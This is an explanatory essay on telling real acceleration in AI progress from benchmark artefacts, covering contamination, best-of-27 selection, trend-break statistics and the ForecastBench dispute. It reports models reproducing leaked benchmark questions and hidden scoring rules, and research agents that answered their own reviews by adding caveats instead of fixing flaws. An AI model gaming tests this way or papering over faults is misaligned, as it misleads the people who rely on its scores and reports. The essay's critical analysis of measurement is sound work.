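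The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the researchers, but quickly abandoned them after trying them on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Their own automated reviews had found many of the faults that the researchers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the work.

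Two papers is a tiny sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also has no earlier result to compare with, so it can't show how quickly agents are improving at open-ended research. But the failures are specific and look like poor judgement. More time or money wouldn't have helped, because the agents didn't use up what they had.

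Agents are also unreliable on simpler work. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* summarises a TechCrunch story about ShellBench, a new benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and the like. Its designers ran every task three times, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task about bills, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments 40.3% of the time across the models tested. ShellBench is another test, but its results explain why a business might hesitate to let an agent handle its accounts.

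Slow adoption and limited ability are hard to separate, because an unreliable agent needs more checking, which discourages adoption. OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff gives a rough idea of the gains where adoption is no longer the main obstacle. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents would do as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

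That is a hypothetical answer from enthusiastic users in the field where agents work best. But suppose it were true of workers who produce 3% of national output, and that everyone else gained nothing. Total output would rise by 2%. If that took three years, it would add less than 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and other influences on productivity could easily hide an effect of that size.

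## How can a real acceleration be told from selection effects and hype?

The speed-up since 2024 is clearest in test scores, which can rise for reasons other than ability. A model may have seen the questions, a company may publish only its luckiest result, and someone who looks hard enough for a bend in a trend will often find one. Most such errors make AI look better than it is, but overstating ability isn't enough to create the appearance of acceleration. The table below assumes that true progress is a steady 10 points a year.

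| Year | True score | Always 5 points too high | Error grows by 2 points every year | Error grows by 5 points a year after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 50 |

A constant error raises the level but leaves the measured rate at 10 points a year. An error that grows steadily makes progress look faster than it is by the same amount every year. The measured rate changes partway through only in the last column, where the error starts growing after year 2. On a logarithmic scale, such as the one for time horizons, a constant percentage error also leaves the measured growth rate unchanged.

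The main question about any suspected error is whether it has grown, and when. METR found a growing error in its own work. A fitting mistake had raised its estimates of recent models' time horizons more than those of earlier models, though the effect was too small to matter much.

The error would also have to be large to explain the whole speed-up. Since the first reasoning models, the frontier on the ECI has risen about 7 points a year faster than before, which adds up to about 12 extra points by June 2026. GPT-4o and o3-mini were about 11 points apart, and they scored 6% and 77% on OTIS Mock AIME. An error would need to make a difference roughly as large as the gap between those two models across most of the index's tests.

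### Questions the model has seen

Contamination raises scores because a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect by training a small model on the questions from six benchmarks, three times over, along with 10,000 ordinary examples. That model scored 10.8 points higher on average than the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples instead.

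The usual check for memorisation is to reword the questions. A model's score should fall if it memorised the originals and stay the same if it has the skill. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models this way on four benchmarks. Rewording can also make questions harder. On one benchmark even uncontaminated models lost about 21 points, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted an uncontaminated model's loss from the other models' losses.

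In an initial test, the method exposed most of the models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. When it was applied to public models, their rankings barely changed, and the typical model gained no more from contamination than the others did. The worst case was a Qwen model, which gained about 16 extra points on GSM8K. Contamination this even is close to the constant kind, which is harmless. But these models are now old, and rewording the questions misses models trained on reworded copies, though newly written questions do catch them.

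*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that contamination separates the apparent rate of progress from the real one. That is true only if contamination is changing, and there is some evidence that it is. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for cases where a model stated rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden scoring tests. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63 tasks, and its successor K3.1 Pro on 9. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. (Textbooks give typical ranges, so this example could be a good guess.)

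Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is a more blatant case. After answering one question, it wrote out the next ones in the test, reproducing a typo in the original. Counting every leaked question as wrong cuts its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moves it from first to last among four models. This overcorrects, since it also cuts the model's score on a set of simple coding problems from 100% to under 4%, and ERNIE can surely solve more than that.

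The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Two versions of one model show that contamination rose at one company, and four models from different companies show that it varies a lot. Showing an acceleration would require measurements from at least three dates. The results also provide little evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have set most of the recent records.

### Practising for the test

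A company can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by training on similar ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that this happens even when everyone acts in good faith, because researchers keep the methods that help on popular benchmarks and drop the rest. It recommends holding back some questions for later checks.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. With the most data, the win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks hardly improved. A general gain in skill should have improved those results too.

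New tests help distinguish real progress from inflated scores, though perhaps not for long. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an established coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, and zero on the new DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that some models had been overperforming on easier, possibly contaminated tests. That may be right, but a weak model would also score zero if the new test were simply too hard for it.

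By November, DeepSWE itself was apparently familiar to some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a comparison between 89 DeepSWE tasks and slightly altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. As with rewording, the altered tasks may be harder, which would explain some of the drop. A model released before DeepSWE would be a good control for this.

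When developers tune models to tasks that a program can check, the models really do get better at those tasks, but their other abilities may not have improved as much. Results in fields nobody has targeted can show whether the improvement is broader. The WeirdML coding tasks are an awkward case because the speed-up didn't appear there.

### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the best score will be too high, because the company has picked the version whose score benefited most from luck.

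To see how much luck affects scores, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so its standard deviation (the typical size of the random error) was about 10. In theory, the highest score among identical versions will be too high by an average of about 6 points for two versions, about 20 points for 27 versions, and about 28 points for 270 versions.

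The error therefore grows quickly at first and then very slowly. A company that goes from one version to 27 gets a jump, but it would need hundreds more to get another half as large. If it tests 27 every year, its scores are always about 20 points too high and its trend is right. The best check is to publish every score, as Singh and colleagues recommend, or to collect new votes on the winner. (Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and anyone can repeat the duplicate test.)

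More frequent releases have a similar effect on a whole industry. The frontier is the best published score, so luck can raise it. If the typical error is 2 points, the best score among two equally good models will be about 1 point too high on average, and the best among twelve about 3 points too high. Going from two releases a year to twelve therefore produces a one-time gain of about 2 points, even if the models are no better.

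A list of records can make progress look faster than it is. In November 2024, Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on the 20th and a newer Gemini on the 21st. No company builds a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several versions at once. Measuring progress per month instead of per release removes most of this effect, and Epoch AI still found an acceleration when it did this.

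### More computation for each answer

A model usually does better if it can think longer or try several times, as Minerva did on MATH. If newer models get more computation during a test than older ones did, their scores rise even where the underlying model hasn't improved.

Whether it is an error to count gains from higher spending per answer as progress depends on the question. A customer who can pay for a better answer does have a better system. But these gains may not last, because companies can raise spending per answer tenfold much more easily from a low base than from a high one. Higher spending could also have steepened the trend from late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and companies started using far more computation per answer. To check, researchers can give every model the same budget or plot scores against cost.

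The software around a model can have the same effect. Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software that runs this test. The difference between a January score and a March score therefore partly reflects the upgrade, unless the older model has been retested with the new software.

### Finding a bend in a straight line

Even perfectly honest scores can seem to speed up by chance. Imagine twelve evenly spaced scores that follow a steady trend, plus random noise. A researcher fits a line with one bend:

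score = a + b × time + c × max(0, time − date of bend)

The last term is zero before the bend, and c is the change in slope after it. If the researcher picks one date before looking at the data and uses the usual 5% significance level, the test will find a change in 5% of series that have none.

If the researcher instead tries a bend at every point from the third to the tenth and keeps the best fit, the false-alarm rate rises to about 17%. It stays below 40%, which is eight times the 5% rate for a single test, because bends at neighbouring points give almost the same fitted line. Half of the false bends go upwards, so about one steady series in twelve will seem to have accelerated.

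The simplest remedy is to choose the break date in advance, for a reason unrelated to the scores. Otherwise, the researcher can require stronger evidence. With twelve points, c must be about 3.1 standard errors from zero, instead of 2.3, to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. Economists have long had this problem with productivity figures. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for a break at an unknown date among the three major advances of the previous fifteen years.

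A penalty for extra parameters also helps, but the choice of penalty matters a lot with so little data. BIC, a common penalty that Epoch AI used for its bent line in April, would still score a bent line better in about a fifth of these steady series. AIC corrected for small samples, another penalty, would do so in about 2%. A bent line that merely scores better is therefore weak evidence. Odds of 6 to 1, the lower of the two figures from Epoch AI's first analysis, are much stronger evidence, because under BIC they turn up in only about 5% of the steady series.

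The best remedy is to wait for more data. If a bend in the middle of the series is barely significant at the 5% level, then six data points later the bent line will predict scores higher than the straight line's by about three and a half times the usual noise, so new results will soon show which line is right.

Trends published before the outcome deserve extra credit because they can't have been selected to fit it. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of prediction questions, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity, so the trend was roughly right but slightly slow.

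Searching through many systems can turn up a significant result by chance, just as searching through many dates can. *The copier line* tested whether each of 527 entries on ForecastBench had beaten the market price that forecasters were shown. Most had clearly done worse. Among the 90 or so that might have been neither better nor worse than the market, chance alone would make about two look significantly better, and two did. One was an AI system from the company Cassi and the other the superforecasters' median. Other people had singled out both before the test, so it is fair to take their results more seriously than if they had been found only by the search.

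### Milestones picked afterwards

People who list AI's achievements in hindsight tend to remember what happened and leave out what didn't, which makes progress look fast. Such lists can also make progress appear to accelerate if journalists and companies pay more attention to each new success. A forecaster can check for this by fixing a list of possible achievements in advance and later scoring every item.

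The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on questions set in 2022, before the outcomes were known. The AI questions alone suggest that forecasters are too cautious about technology, but the same set included carbon capture, where they had expected far too much progress. A list of technological surprises compiled in 2025 would probably have left carbon capture out.

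### Errors that hide an acceleration

Other errors can make progress look slower than it is. A saturated test can't show further progress, and faulty questions can put the highest achievable score well below 100%. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that a model had often failed and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 of the test's 500 tasks, so a system that solved every solvable task would score around 84%. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown.

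The same test was also contaminated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case by using a memorized detail from later release notes. Contamination raises scores and broken tasks lower them, and the total score doesn't show how far the two errors cancel. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken.

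Public data also miss progress in unreleased models. If companies always wait three months before releasing a model, the public trend lags by three months but has the correct slope. If the wait grows from three months to seven while true progress continues at 14 points a year, the public frontier ends up nearly 5 points lower than it would have been with a constant wait, and outsiders could easily miss an acceleration inside the companies.

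### Who gains from the claim?

AI companies benefit from emphasizing rapid progress when they raise money or hire, and from playing it down when a regulator asks whether their research is getting out of control. Google's statements about Gemini 4 fit this pattern, since its safety report made AI's role in the company's research sound smaller than an executive did in an interview.

A company's motive for making a claim can be a good reason to check it, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. A company might want to retire a benchmark because a rival is winning on it. But OpenAI published examples of the faulty tests and of models, including its own, reciting the answers, and readers can judge those examples whatever the motive was.

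The argument over ForecastBench has interested parties on both sides. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and benefits from attention to it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if AI could do the job. In the summary of its February 2026 survey report, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress" because they gave the earliest date for AI to win.

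Good Judgment compared the summary with the full report and found that many superforecasters had expected an early win for reasons that made it less impressive. Their reasons were that the human scores dated from 2024, many questions favoured whoever could look up the most data, and new AI systems kept entering. One respondent pointed out that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass by luck, as in the best-of-27 problem.

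Good Judgment was right that "bullish" gave the wrong impression, but its claim that the full report told a very different story was too strong. The institute's summary had the same dates as the full report and included the dispute over what the milestone would mean. The summary did leave out the reasons, but Good Judgment's headline could have led people who read nothing else to think the dates were wrong.

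They clashed again in July over the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute found no statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and the superforecasters. This doesn't show that they are equal, because noisy data make differences hard to find. The post lists overlapping error margins and the old human scores as caveats.

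Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objected that AI systems might just be copying the market prices in their instructions. One earlier model's forecasts had matched those prices almost perfectly. *The copier line* shows that this is a serious problem for most systems but not for the best one. On the benchmark's scale, submitting the market price scores 70.9, and a typical baseline model given that price scores only 68.1. The best system, Cassi's, scored 76.6, which also beats the 72.3 it could have got by copying a fresher price.

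*The copier line* also found that the superforecasters' published score had fallen from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although they hadn't made any new forecasts. The scale had shifted because the pool of questions got harder. On a chart of published scores, part of AI's apparent progress in closing the gap with the superforecasters would have come from this drop.

### A checklist for one headline

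Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) is a good headline to practise on because its claim is bold and the evidence is public.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it claim a high level or a rising rate? | A high level. It makes no claim about acceleration. |
| Did everyone take the same test at the same time? | Not on ForecastBench. In the Metaculus Cup they did, and humans came first and second, with an AI third. |
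| How many attempts were there? | Hundreds on ForecastBench, though others had named the top system before the test against market prices. |
| Could the score come from something besides ability? | Copying explains most systems' scores but not the best one's. |
| Has the scale changed? | Yes, so published scores from different months aren't comparable. |
| Who gains? | AI forecasting companies if it is true, and Good Judgment if it isn't. |
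| What would settle it? | New human forecasts on current questions, which the institute planned for autumn 2026. |

The headline was a little early, since two people had just beaten every machine in the most direct contest, but it was right that AI had come close to the best human forecasters. Proving acceleration would also require scores from several dates, all on the same scale.
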